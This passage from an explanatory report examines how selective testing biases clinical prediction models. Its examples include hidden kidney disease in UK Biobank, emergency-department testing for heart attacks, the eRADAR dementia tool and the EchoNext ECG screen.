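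In the model, doctors tested an estimated 58% of people with undiagnosed late disease every six months, compared with an average of 2.5% of everyone else. Among people with early disease or none, the odds of being tested were 10.36 times as high for those with diabetes as for those without it, 2.78 times as high for those with hypertension, and 0.69 times as high for women as for men. The estimated chance of progressing from early to late disease was 12.5% per six months, which implies that progression takes four years on average. By the end, about 58% of people with kidney disease had been diagnosed, as had 80% of those who also had diabetes.

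Against the new labels, the observed-to-expected ratios were:

| | Uncorrected | Sex, ethnicity and deprivation left out | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| Without diabetes | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.01 |
| With diabetes | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Women | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Non-White participants | 1.30 | 1.61 | 0.96 |

Leaving out sex, ethnicity and deprivation, which is often done to make models fairer, made the underestimation worse for women and for non-White participants. With other features held equal, diabetes roughly doubled the odds of a kidney diagnosis in the uncorrected model but raised them by only about half in the corrected model. This suggests that a good part of its apparent effect came from closer monitoring of people with diabetes.

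### Which reference group?

The paper describes the reference group in two incompatible ways. In the text, the group is White men outside the most deprived fifth of areas who have diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease. But the equation for the reference testing rate multiplies the effects of all three conditions by zero, as it would for men who have none of them.

Judging by the fitted testing rates, the researchers probably used the version described in the text, and the equation is probably a mistake. At the cohort's average age of 56.6, the equation gives a testing rate of about 1.4% per six months and the text gives about 33%. The actual average was 2.5%. The equation would leave the rate unchanged for the White men it describes, lower it for people with diabetes or hypertension, and raise it for most women without either condition, but only from about 1.0% to 1.4% at the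 average age. Those changes could hardly have raised the number of diagnoses by half.

The reference group is therefore narrower than "people with diabetes", a group that also needed some correction. It includes at most the 3,019 participants with diabetes, and probably far fewer, because its members must have all three conditions. The 33% depends heavily on the assumption that the conditions' effects combine as the formula specifies. The standard is also demanding, because 98% of people tested at that rate would have at least one test in five years. A health service could hardly offer that to everyone, so the target is closer to screening the whole population than to ordinary good care.

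For a few people, the reference rate is lower than their own. Non-White participants and those in the most deprived areas had more tests than others with the same conditions, perhaps because they had illnesses that the researchers did not include. The researchers suggest leaving ethnicity and deprivation out of the intervention if these differences seem misleading.

### A score based on the method's own labels

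Unlike in the simulations, nobody knows what would have happened in the kidney study at the reference testing rate, so the researchers scored all the models against labels from their own hidden Markov model. The fall from 1.51 to 1.01 is therefore not independent evidence that the corrected risks are right.

The prediction models were logistic regressions. A standard logistic regression predicts exactly as many cases in its training data as the labels contain, both in total and within any group that has its own yes-or-no input, such as people with diabetes. The uncorrected model therefore predicted about 3,524 cases, and a ratio of 1.51 means that relabelling had raised the total to roughly 5,300. The corrected model learned from the labels with the higher total, so its ratio was bound to be close to 1, even if the researchers had assigned the 1,800 extra diagnoses at random. Benitez-Aurioles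 and colleagues adjusted for overfitting by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data, but each repetition also created its own labels. The improvement they report in net benefit, a measure that weighs cases found against false alarms, has the same weakness.

The AUC was 0.732 with or without the correction. A practice that used the model only to rank patients would probably have gained little from the correction, even by the method's own standard. It matters more to a practice that tests everyone above a fixed risk.

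Other research offers some support. The four-year progression time is consistent with published studies, and the researchers cite the Oxford Renal Cohort Study, which screened people aged 60 and over in the UK, as evidence that about half of cases had a diagnosis. *Change in glomerular filtration rate over time* (Hirst, Taal and colleagues, 2022) reports that 56% of that study's confirmed cases were already known and that screening found the rest. The agreement with 58% is reassuring but loose, because the Biobank participants were younger on average and none had a kidney diagnosis at the start. An overall figure also can't confirm that the method assigned the missing cases to the right groups.

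### Slow testing or fast disease

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assumed a single progression rate because fast progression was hard to distinguish from infrequent testing in their data. Other researchers have met similar limits. In *An identifiability problem in a state model for partly undetected chronic diseases*, Brinks (2015) used a counterexample to show that researchers cannot in general determine how often a partly undiagnosed disease begins, even from repeated population surveys with deaths recorded in between. *A general two-stage progressive model of cancer natural history to project downstaging* (2023) has to assume how long cancers stay undetected, because this cannot be estimated from the number of diagnoses alone.

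The researchers in the kidney study also assumed that doctors test people with early disease exactly as often as healthy people, since neither group has symptoms. They could then estimate the testing rate directly from negative tests, and use the stage at diagnosis mainly to estimate how fast the disease progresses. Without this assumption, the fitting program did not converge.

The assumption depends on complete records. A negative result counted if the record contained the laboratory value, but an early case counted only if somebody had coded the diagnosis. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease*, note that early stages are less likely to have a code than later ones. Missing codes would make early diagnoses look scarce, so the model would estimate that the disease progresses too fast and that too few people have hidden early disease. Close monitoring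 does not solve this problem. In English practices, Sisk, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis codes underestimate chronic kidney disease incidence compared with eGFR-based evidence*, found codes incomplete among people with type 2 diabetes. (The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood.)

The assumption that the disease progresses at the same rate in men and women is also doubtful. *Sex and Gender Differences in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that it progresses faster in men and that women are diagnosed less often. If progression is faster in men, a shared rate is too fast for women, who would spend longer in the early stage and have more hidden disease than the method estimates. But the evidence is mixed. *Sex Differences in 6-Year Change in eGFR and ACR* found no overall difference between men and women in the decline of kidney function in a multi-ethnic population,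 though women declined faster in some ethnic groups and men in others.

Kidney disease does not always worsen. In the Oxford cohort, 82 of 394 people with stage 1 to 4 disease (21%) had normal results at some point during follow-up. Some of this is probably measurement noise, which a hidden Markov model can allow for. *Statistical models for the deterioration of kidney function* also assumes that true kidney function only declines, but allows for measurements that wrongly place a patient in a neighbouring stage. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume that tests are perfect, so their model cannot account for such errors.

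The Markov assumption is another simplification, because it gives someone who has had early disease for five years the same chance of progressing as someone who developed it last month. *A Bayesian Prevalence‐Incidence Mixture Model for Screening Outcomes With Misclassification* calls such constant rates too restrictive for many cancer screening settings.

### Data that could test the correction

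Repeated measurements of the same patients can separate fast disease from slow testing. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, modelled heart failure with a severity score that rises in a straight line:

severity at time t = severity at the first visit + rate of progression × t.

In Chiang and colleagues' model, patients visit more often as severity rises, but groups can differ in starting severity, rate of progression, and visit rate at a given severity. They prove that the records determine all of these if test results and symptoms reflect severity in the same way in every group. They estimated that Black patients in a New York hospital system saw providers for heart failure 10% less often than White patients at the same severity. The method needs several measurements per patient after care begins, but Benitez-Aurioles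 and colleagues stop following patients at diagnosis.

The UK Biobank may already have some of the data needed for an independent test, because it took blood and urine samples at recruitment whether or not a doctor had ordered them. *Assessment of Cystatin C Level for Risk Stratification* excluded only 33,491 of 502,536 participants for missing laboratory results. Researchers could compare the disease stage measured at recruitment with the stage the hidden Markov model infers, separately for women and men and for people with and without diabetes. They could then follow everyone whose samples showed disease and measure how long each group waited for a recorded diagnosis.

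Published counts allow a rough first comparison. After the exclusions for missing data, about 5% of participants had raised levels of the protein albumin in their urine at recruitment, one sign of kidney disease. If the 3,524 diagnoses were 58% of all cases, the hidden Markov model implies that 4.9% had kidney disease of any kind five years later. Some of the 5% already had a diagnosis, and a single raised result may be temporary, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the method may still find too few hidden cases.

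*A genetic and clinical risk factor algorithm* (Rodwell, Ioannidis and Kim, 2026) compares measured kidney function with recorded diagnoses for 243,703 Biobank participants. Only 72,562 of them had both blood and urine measurements, and early kidney disease usually shows up only in urine. The study also lacked diagnosis dates, which are needed to test for delay.

A single sample at recruitment cannot show who fell ill later or how fast the disease progressed. Researchers would have to retest the same people to find out, including those who feel well. The Oxford study repeated abnormal tests after three months to confirm them, and some participants returned every year. If a cohort like this also had complete practice records, researchers could fit the hidden Markov model to the records alone and check its estimates against the repeated tests.

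## Checking predictions in untested patients: the evidence on heart attacks

A developer who cannot retest patients usually judges a model by the patients doctors tested. That can mislead even if every test is accurate, because doctors choose whom to test partly by the same signs the model uses. Two studies of heart attacks therefore looked at what later happened to untested patients. In one, doctors seemed to have overlooked many people at high risk. In the other, the untested patients the models ranked highest tended to be the least likely to come to harm.

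### Scores measured in tested patients

Verification bias is an error in measured accuracy that comes from counting only patients whose diagnosis somebody has confirmed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. In an invented example, a model flags some of 1,000 patients as high-risk, and doctors then test 90% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others:

| | All patients | Tested patients |
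|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 80 | 72 |
| Ill, not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 81 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 97% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 47% | 47% |

Data from tested patients exaggerate both the model's sensitivity and its false alarm rate. Among these patients, the model seems to miss almost nobody who is ill and to flag half of those who are healthy. But the share of flagged patients who are ill is correct, so the correction starts with that share. If 47% of all 170 flagged patients are ill, that is 80 people, and if 2 in 83 of the 830 others are ill, that is another 20. The model therefore flags 80 of the 100 ill patients, a true sensitivity of 80%.

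According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, those shares are unbiased only if doctors choose whom to test by the model's result alone. Suppose they again test 83 of the 830 unflagged patients, but pick those who look unwell and find 10 of the 20 who are ill. The correction now estimates that 100 of the 830 are ill, so the sensitivity appears to be 44%.

Which scores go wrong depends on how doctors choose. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that gave every one of them the correct risk. Its AUC was 0.84. They then hid some of the diagnoses and scored the model on the rest:

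| Patients with a known diagnosis | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly those whose risk is close to 50% | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly those whose risk is very high or very low | 0.91 | Correct |
| All healthy patients and half of the ill ones | 0.84 | Predicted risks look too high |
| All ill patients and half of the healthy ones | 0.84 | Predicted risks look too low |

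When the choice of whom to test depends only on the patient's features, tested and untested patients with the same features have the same risk, so calibration stays correct. The AUC changes because borderline patients are harder to rank than clear cases. When the choice depends only on the disease itself, the AUC stays correct, because tested ill patients resemble all ill patients and tested healthy patients resemble all healthy patients. But the proportion who are ill changes, which makes calibration worse. Real doctors respond to both features and disease, so both scores can be wrong. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their probability of being tested corrected every score, but Corbin and colleagues had set those probabilities themselves.

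A model can also create the problem once a hospital uses it. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford records to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal, so that an alert could discourage doctors from ordering tests with a predictable result. If doctors follow the alerts, the records will contain test results only for the uncertain cases, which are harder to predict. In a simulated deployment, the AUC appeared to fall by up to 20% although the models had not changed. A drop like this could lead a hospital to abandon a model that still works.

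One proposal is to withhold a random share of the alerts. If the hospital withholds 5% of them, each patient whose alert was withheld counts as 20 patients in the weighted AUC. In the simulations, this weighted AUC matched the true one, but the estimate becomes unstable when very few alerts are withheld. The method works because the hospital sets the probability of withholding an alert, whereas nobody can set the probabilities of choices doctors made years ago. It also covers only patients for whom a doctor was about to order a test, so it can't reveal disease that no doctor suspected.

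### Emergency patients with a possible heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) had to judge a model in untested patients. They studied how emergency doctors test for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into those arteries, injects dye and looks for blockages on an X-ray. The cardiologist can open a blocked artery during the same procedure with a small tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise or after a drug that makes it work harder.

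The data came from 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. The researchers left out patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis or a recent blockage. Only 2.9% of the visits led to either test within ten days. For tested patients, the label was 1 if they received a stent or bypass surgery in those ten days, and 14.6% did. The model used 16,405 features available when the patient arrived, including earlier diagnoses, past laboratory results and the main symptom. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the patients, and most of the results are for the remaining quarter.

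A stent is an imperfect sign of a blockage, since cardiologists may give stents to some patients who don't need them. This would make testing look more productive than it is, so it can't explain a finding that many tests are wasteful. The table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. Its last column covers everyone whose risk fell in the same range.

| Predicted risk | Tests followed by a stent or bypass | Cost per year of life saved | Visits that led to a test |
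|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which many health economists would consider acceptable. But the average includes tests that almost never find anything. If the hospital dropped every test predicted to cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, it would drop 62.4% of its tests. This half of the study is fairly reliable because these patients' test results are known.

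Predictions are harder to check in untested patients. More than 60% of visits in the highest risk range ended without a test, but the doctors may have had good reasons not to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that the model's predictions for these patients cannot be right. If they were, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 more positive tests, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same sample.

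Doctors usually had information that was missing from the model's data. Some of the patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, during the visit. When the researchers added these recordings to the model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one, and for all the untested patients at highest risk. This is direct evidence against the assumption that the record contains every reason for testing.

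### Later adverse events

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients in the next 30 days. They counted new diagnoses of heart muscle damage if these were confirmed by a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. They also counted dangerous heart rhythms and deaths from any cause. An untreated blockage can lead to any of these. They could count events other than deaths only if the patient returned to the same health system, so they probably missed some.

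Across all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had an event. Under widely used rules, emergency doctors should consider a test when the risk is above 2%, so most of these patients didn't need one. But events became much more common as predicted risk rose. Among untested patients whose predicted risk matched that of the top tenth of tested patients, 15.6% had an event, compared with 6.8% for the next tenth. These groups made up only 0.15% and 0.75% of untested patients.

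The events show that the patients were at high risk, but a doctor may have recognised the risk and judged the patient too frail for a stent. The researchers had already excluded visits in which doctors diagnosed heart damage or found raised troponin. The high-risk untested patients also averaged 58.5 years old, close to the 57.8 of tested patients and ten years younger on average than those with a recorded reason to avoid the procedure.

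A further check looks at untested patients who also had no ECG. An ECG is cheap and harmless, and doctors order one for anybody they suspect of a heart problem, including people too frail for a stent, because the result still guides drugs and monitoring. Doctors therefore probably didn't suspect a heart problem in patients without one. In the top quarter of predicted risk, 19.1% of all patients had neither a test for blockage nor an ECG, and 4.3% of these had an adverse event. Among untested patients without a troponin result, the rate was 6.6%. Both rates are lower than the 7.5% for all untested patients in that risk range, so doctors did know something about which patients were at risk, but both are significantly above 2%.

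The check is persuasive evidence that these patients were frail, but weaker evidence that a blockage present at the visit caused their later events. Any death within 30 days counts as an event, whatever its cause, and deaths made up nearly half of the events in the top quarter. Some blockages may also have formed after the visit, so an emergency doctor could not have found them.

### Shifts that test more

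Better evidence that tests would have helped comes from a natural experiment, in which chance exposes similar people to different treatment. Triage staff see each patient first, and some teams prompt more testing than others, so two similar patients who arrive at the same hour on different Mondays may have different chances of being tested. The triage team plays a similar role to the persuasive interviewer in the HIV surveys, but the researchers used differences between teams to estimate the benefit of testing rather than the number of undetected cases.

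The analysis covered the first visits of 123,289 patients. For each patient, Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated how often doctors tested the other patients on the same shift. They then compared outcomes between high- and low-testing shifts, adjusting for predicted risk, year, week, day and hour. On average, patients on high-testing shifts did no better. But among patients in the highest range of predicted risk, mortality over the following year was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones.

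The experiment requires that shifts differ only in testing. Patients' age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease were similar across shifts, and their predicted risk differed very little. But a triage nurse who notices that a patient is sweating may also improve that patient's care in ways other than testing.

The size of the effect suggests that something else contributed. The researchers estimate that doctors tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients on the quarter of shifts with the least testing and 32.3% on the quarter with the most. If this lowered mortality by 2.6 points, then every ten extra tests prevented about one death. Only 7.7% of patients in this risk range died within a year, so this would be possible only if doctors gave the extra tests to patients much more likely to die than the rest. The estimate is also imprecise, since the term that links the benefit to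 predicted risk is only about twice its standard error. A reduction in mortality is believable, but 34% is probably too high.

Low-testing shifts cut useful tests as well as wasteful ones. Low-risk patients were tested less often (0.4%, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts), but testing fell nearly as steeply among high-risk patients. A developer who uses the best-monitored group as the standard for timely testing would therefore include its wasteful tests along with its useful ones.

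Mullainathan and Obermeyer's ideal policy would drop 62.4% of current tests and add new ones equal to 15.6% of the current number, for a net cut of 46.8%. They deliberately keep the 15.6% cautious by counting only patients in the highest risk range and raising their testing only to the rate on the quarter of shifts that tested most. If they instead use the model's predicted risks for untested patients, the added tests equal 99.5% of the current number. The range is wide because so little is known about patients who go untested on every shift.

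The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients with Medicare, where 52.6% of tests looked wasteful and missed tests equaled at least 17.9% of the number performed. These data came from insurance claims, which lacked ECGs, troponin results and shift times, so they could not repeat the checks for frailty or the natural experiment. An earlier study of CT scans for blood clots in the lung, *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, also found both overuse and underuse, but it assumed that researchers can recover the true risk from the recorded features.

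Even in the highest risk range, some patients may not need a test. Baicker and Obermeyer note in *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care* (2022) that a doctor may see a bruise that explains the chest pain, which is information unavailable to the algorithm. They reported that a randomised trial of the algorithm was under way.

### Which signs doctors overweight

The study also helps to explain why testing doesn't follow risk. A model with 49 variables best predicted doctors' decisions to test, while predicting test results took 224. Doctors seem to consider a sensible but short list of variables. They also give too much weight to typical symptoms. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to have a test. In Chang and colleagues' terms, the line between tested and untested patients is not parallel to the line between ill and healthy ones.

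Differences between groups were small, and not all were in the expected direction. At equal predicted risk, doctors tested Hispanic patients less often than others, but women more often than men. The result for women depends on how the model estimates risk, which it learned from stents and bypass operations. If cardiologists treat women less readily than men with the same blockage, the model will underestimate women's risk, and ordinary testing of women will look excessive.

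### Disease that an ECG cannot show

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model ranked untested patients in roughly the right order, though it overestimated their risk. Schubert and colleagues describe a situation in which the order reverses. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart muscle. Some forms show clearly on an ECG. Others can occur with a normal ECG, including many cases of unstable angina, in which blood flow falls without measurable damage to the muscle.

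Suppose that a model sees only the ECG, X, and let U be 1 if the patient has disease that the ECG cannot show. Hidden disease is by definition equally common whatever the ECG looks like, so in the whole population it is simply unpredictable. Doctors, however, also know about symptoms and blood tests. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease among tested patients with a given ECG are

odds in the population × P(T = 1 | X, U = 1) ÷ P(T = 1 | X, U = 0),

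and among untested patients they are

odds in the population × P(T = 0 | X, U = 1) ÷ P(T = 0 | X, U = 0).

If the ECG looks reassuring, doctors test few people without some other cause for alarm. The first ratio is then large, and hidden disease is common among those they do test. If the ECG looks worrying, they test nearly everyone, and the ratio is close to 1. In an invented example:

| | Reassuring ECG | Worrying ECG |
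|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With hidden disease | 100 | 100 |
| With disease that the ECG can show | 20 | 300 |
| Tested, of those with hidden disease | 60 (60%) | 90 (90%) |
| Tested, of everyone else | 45 (5%) | 720 (80%) |
| Ill, of all patients | 12% | 40% |
| Ill, of tested patients | 61 of 105 (58%) | 330 of 810 (41%) |
| Ill, of untested patients | 59 of 895 (7%) | 70 of 190 (37%) |

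For a reassuring ECG, the ratio is 60% ÷ 5% = 12. Multiplying the population odds of 1 to 9 by 12 gives odds of 12 to 9, so 57% of tested patients with a reassuring ECG have hidden disease, compared with 11% of those with a worrying ECG. A model trained on tested patients therefore learns that a reassuring ECG means a higher risk. That is correct for tested patients, but a hospital would want to find missed disease among the untested, and there the model ranks people with reassuring ECGs, whose risk is 7%, above people with worrying ECGs, whose risk is 37%.

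The order reverses when the gap in hidden disease among tested patients (here 57% − 11% = 46 points) is larger than the opposite gap in visible disease (30% − 2% = 28 points). Training on more data would make the model produce the wrong order more consistently.

### The simulation and the failure of weighting

Schubert and colleagues simulated this with a signal X between 0 and 1. As X rose, the risk of visible disease rose from 5% to 35%, while hidden disease was unrelated to X. A warning sign that was not among the model's inputs was present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of others. Under fully targeted testing, doctors tested 90% of patients with the sign and tested the rest at a rate that rose with X from 5% to 90%. The researchers calculated the exact risk among tested patients, so the results contain no error from fitting a model.

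With hidden disease making up 70% of cases, testing shifted gradually from random to fully targeted. The AUC among untested patients first rose slightly, because doctors were removing hidden cases from that group. It then fell, dropping below 0.5 (a reversed ranking) a little over halfway to fully targeted testing and ending at 0.38. In a second series, with testing fully targeted throughout, the ranking reversed once hidden disease made up more than about 35% to 40% of cases. Neither targeted testing nor hidden disease alone was enough to reverse the ranking.

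They then compared four ways of training a model on tested patients and scored each on the untested:

| Training method | AUC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| All disease, no weighting | 0.378 |
| All disease, weighted by the testing probability given X | 0.378 |
| All disease, weighted by the true testing probability, including the warning sign | 0.638 |
| Visible disease only, no weighting | 0.638 |

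Weighting on the model's own inputs made no difference, since patients with the same ECG again had the same weight. Weighting worked when it included the sign that doctors had acted on, even though the model itself used only X. A developer who has symptoms or troponin results for past patients could use them in the weights and still build a model that needs only an ECG. A model trained on visible disease ranked patients just as well without any information about testing. This approach requires labels that separate the forms of disease, and its predicted risks were less accurate because they left out the hidden cases.

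### Three models that rank untested patients in reverse

To look for the pattern in real patients, Schubert and colleagues used public data from the emergency department of an urban teaching hospital. They took three ECG models that other teams had pretrained on large collections of recordings and trained them further on 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation. The label was again a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They then scored the models' predictions against major cardiac events and deaths in the next 30 days, using 65,854 visits without a catheterisation or stress test.

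| | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | 30-day events, untested patients | 30-day deaths, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

A developer who looked only at catheterised patients would have three respectable models. Among the untested, all of them did worse than guessing.

In a second experiment, they trained models on 14,367 ECGs from Chongqing, China, where every patient had undergone an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries and doctors had recorded the form of disease. They then applied these models, without further training, to the emergency patients at the hospital from the first experiment. The table gives the AUC for each model's own target in Chongqing and for 30-day events in the emergency patients.

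| Trained to predict | Own target | Events, catheterised patients | Events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary occlusion (an artery fully or almost fully blocked) | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

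Among untested patients, the share with an event rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores for coronary occlusion to 30.5% in the highest. For unstable angina scores, it fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. The model for any acute coronary syndrome gave high scores to both kinds of patient, so events were most common at the two ends of its range and its AUC was close to that of guessing. Unstable angina made up 70% of its training cases, which matches the share of hidden disease in the simulation.

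### Are these events missed heart attacks?

Schubert and colleagues state that a 30-day event is not proof of a missed diagnosis. Some missed cases cause no event, and many events have other causes. Among their untested visits, 12.7% were followed by an event and 4.6% by a death, compared with 1.1% and 0.4% in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data. These rates suggest that other causes matter a great deal. The newer study includes only visits with an ECG, so doctors were already concerned about these patients' hearts. Many were probably seriously ill people for whom doctors had considered catheterisation and decided against it.

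Frailty could reverse the ranking without any hidden disease. A patient with a badly damaged heart may have a very abnormal ECG, be a poor candidate for a stent and die within weeks. A model trained to predict stents could learn from similar catheterised patients to give such people low scores. Among untested patients, those most likely to die would then get the lowest scores. The researchers find it reassuring that the results were similar for deaths and for events with raised troponin, but frail patients have more of both, so the similarity does not distinguish between the two explanations.

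The result for unstable angina has another possible cause. In the Chongqing data, patients with heart attacks counted as negative cases for unstable angina, and they made up about 23% of the negative cases. The model could learn to treat the ECG signs of a heart attack as evidence against unstable angina, and so give its lowest scores to the patients in most danger. Its AUC for events was already below 0.5 among catheterised patients, which fits this explanation. The figure of 0.310 is therefore weaker evidence for the mechanism than it first appears. The three models trained on stents and bypass surgery don't have this flaw, because their label did not count one form of the disease as the absence of another.

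The mathematics and the simulation leave little doubt that hidden disease and selective testing can reverse a ranking. The hospital data make it likely that rankings do reverse in practice, but they don't establish why. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's checks could narrow down the cause. Researchers can't study patients without an ECG, because everyone in the newer study had one, but they could repeat the analysis in patients without a troponin test, or compare shifts that test more with shifts that test less. Whatever the cause, a hospital that used any of the three models to look for missed disease among untested patients would send its doctors to the wrong people.

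### Choosing a target that the inputs can reveal

The models in the two heart studies had different inputs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model used the patient's main symptom and thousands of features from the patient's history. It also used a prediction of adverse events from a model that the researchers had trained on untested patients. Its success is therefore no evidence that a model trained only on tested patients will rank untested patients correctly.

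A correct diagnosis can still be a bad label if the model's inputs contain no signs of the disease it is supposed to predict. The five choices in the earlier specification for diabetes concern the test and the patients, so Schubert and colleagues' argument adds a condition on the model's inputs. If the inputs lack signs of the disease, the developer can add more, such as symptoms and troponin for acute coronary syndrome, or choose a narrower target, such as coronary occlusion.

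Schubert and colleagues expect the same difficulty with breast cancer. One early form often shows up on a mammogram as specks of calcium, but invasive lobular cancer can be invisible on a mammogram, so doctors find it by other means. A model trained to predict every biopsy-confirmed cancer from mammograms would learn from both kinds of cases, including cancers that the images may not show.

Narrowing the target can harm patients. Someone with unstable angina and a normal ECG will get a low score from a model for coronary occlusion, and a doctor who reads that score as a low risk of any heart disease could send the patient home. The hospital has to make clear that the score predicts only coronary occlusion, and keep other ways of finding other heart disease.

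The inputs may also reveal a larger share of disease in some groups than in others. Schubert and colleagues do not examine this, but their simulation suggests that if 20% of cases were hidden in one group and 60% in another, models trained separately on each group's tested patients could rank untested people correctly in the first group and in reverse order in the second. A developer who checked the models only in patients with a test result might think both were sound.

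## Collecting diagnoses by testing everyone in a sample

Researchers can avoid guessing untested patients' results by testing everyone in a sample, regardless of what their doctors suspected. If the reference test is good, the results come close to the idealised diagnosis target. A developer can train a model on these results or use them to check a model trained on ordinary records. In practice, some people decline the test, or doctors still influence who has it, so even the best examples have gaps.

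### Dementia in a regularly examined cohort

About half of people with dementia are undiagnosed, as are 90% of those with mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline in memory or thinking (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*). Barnes and others developed eRADAR, a tool that searches health records for signs of unrecognised dementia. The diagnoses used as its labels came from a long-running study of older members of Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system. The study regularly assesses every participant and uses a research protocol to identify new dementia (*Patient and caregiver perspectives on a tool to increase recognition of undiagnosed dementia*).

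The researchers compared the study's diagnoses with the same people's health records to find dementia that no doctor had recorded. *Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment* (Lozano, 2026) lists some of the predictors they used, including age, stroke, diabetes, sleep problems and poor balance.

These labels are close to true disease status, because staff examine people whether or not anyone suspects dementia. A diagnosis is late by at most about the time between two assessments. But the participants are volunteers from one health system, and people whose memory is failing may be more likely to drop out. Yates Coley, who led a later test of eRADAR in ordinary clinics, told the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2022) that eRADAR's developers had worked in a "limited research setting".

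Barnes and colleagues then tried eRADAR in a randomised trial at Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They selected patients aged 65 or over with no recorded dementia and scores in the top 15%. For Black patients at UCSF they used the top 20%, so that the tool would detect the same share of cases. The intervention group resembles universal testing, because staff invited every selected patient in it to a "brain health" visit with a short test of memory and thinking.

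| | Kaiser Permanente Washington | UCSF |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients in the trial | 3,417 | 1,271 |
| Completed the visit, of those invited | 29% | 31% |
| Possible dementia, of those who completed it | 17% | 21% |
| Mild cognitive impairment, of those who completed it | 32% | 31% |

About half of those who came seemed to be impaired. Most people with scores in the top 15% never came, so the trial did not show that half of that group was impaired, although Lozano's article quotes one of the researchers as saying so. *Characteristics Associated with Primary Care–Based Dementia Screening Visit Completion in the eRADAR Study* (Karliner, Dublin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 506 of 1,709 invited patients at Kaiser Permanente Washington completed the visit. If 49% of the 506 were impaired, that is about 15% of everyone invited. The other 1,203 have no results, so the true share could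 be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

Visit completion rates were also 52% to 74% lower among older patients than younger ones, and among Black, Asian and (at UCSF) Spanish-speaking patients than among White patients. A developer who retrained eRADAR on data from these visits would therefore have the fewest labels for some of the groups that most need better labels.

The visits can't show how much dementia eRADAR misses, because nobody with a low score had a visit. They also produced only possible diagnoses, and each patient's own doctor could choose whether to follow up. The preliminary results do not compare the number of diagnoses with the number under usual care. Kaiser Permanente Washington has nevertheless begun adding eRADAR to its records system.

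### Heart scans for patients nobody had referred

The EchoNext model screens ordinary ECGs for structural heart disease, such as faulty valves or weak heart muscle. Doctors normally diagnose these diseases with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The developers trained EchoNext on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,000 patients, according to NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system where they work.

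An echocardiogram is a good reference test, but doctors chose who had one. EchoNext was therefore trained on patients whom doctors had referred, and its developers had to check whether it also worked for other patients. For eight months they ran it on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling the patients' doctors. It flagged 9% as high-risk. Within a year, 55% of the flagged patients had their first scan, and nearly three quarters of those had structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for first scans.

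This shows that EchoNext can pick out new cases, but doctors still chose whom to scan. The hospital estimates that scanning the remaining 45% might have found about 2,000 more cases, assuming disease was as common among them as among those scanned. Doctors had probably scanned the patients with the most worrying symptoms, so the real number may well be lower. From the results alone, the share of flagged patients with disease could be from about 40% to 85%.

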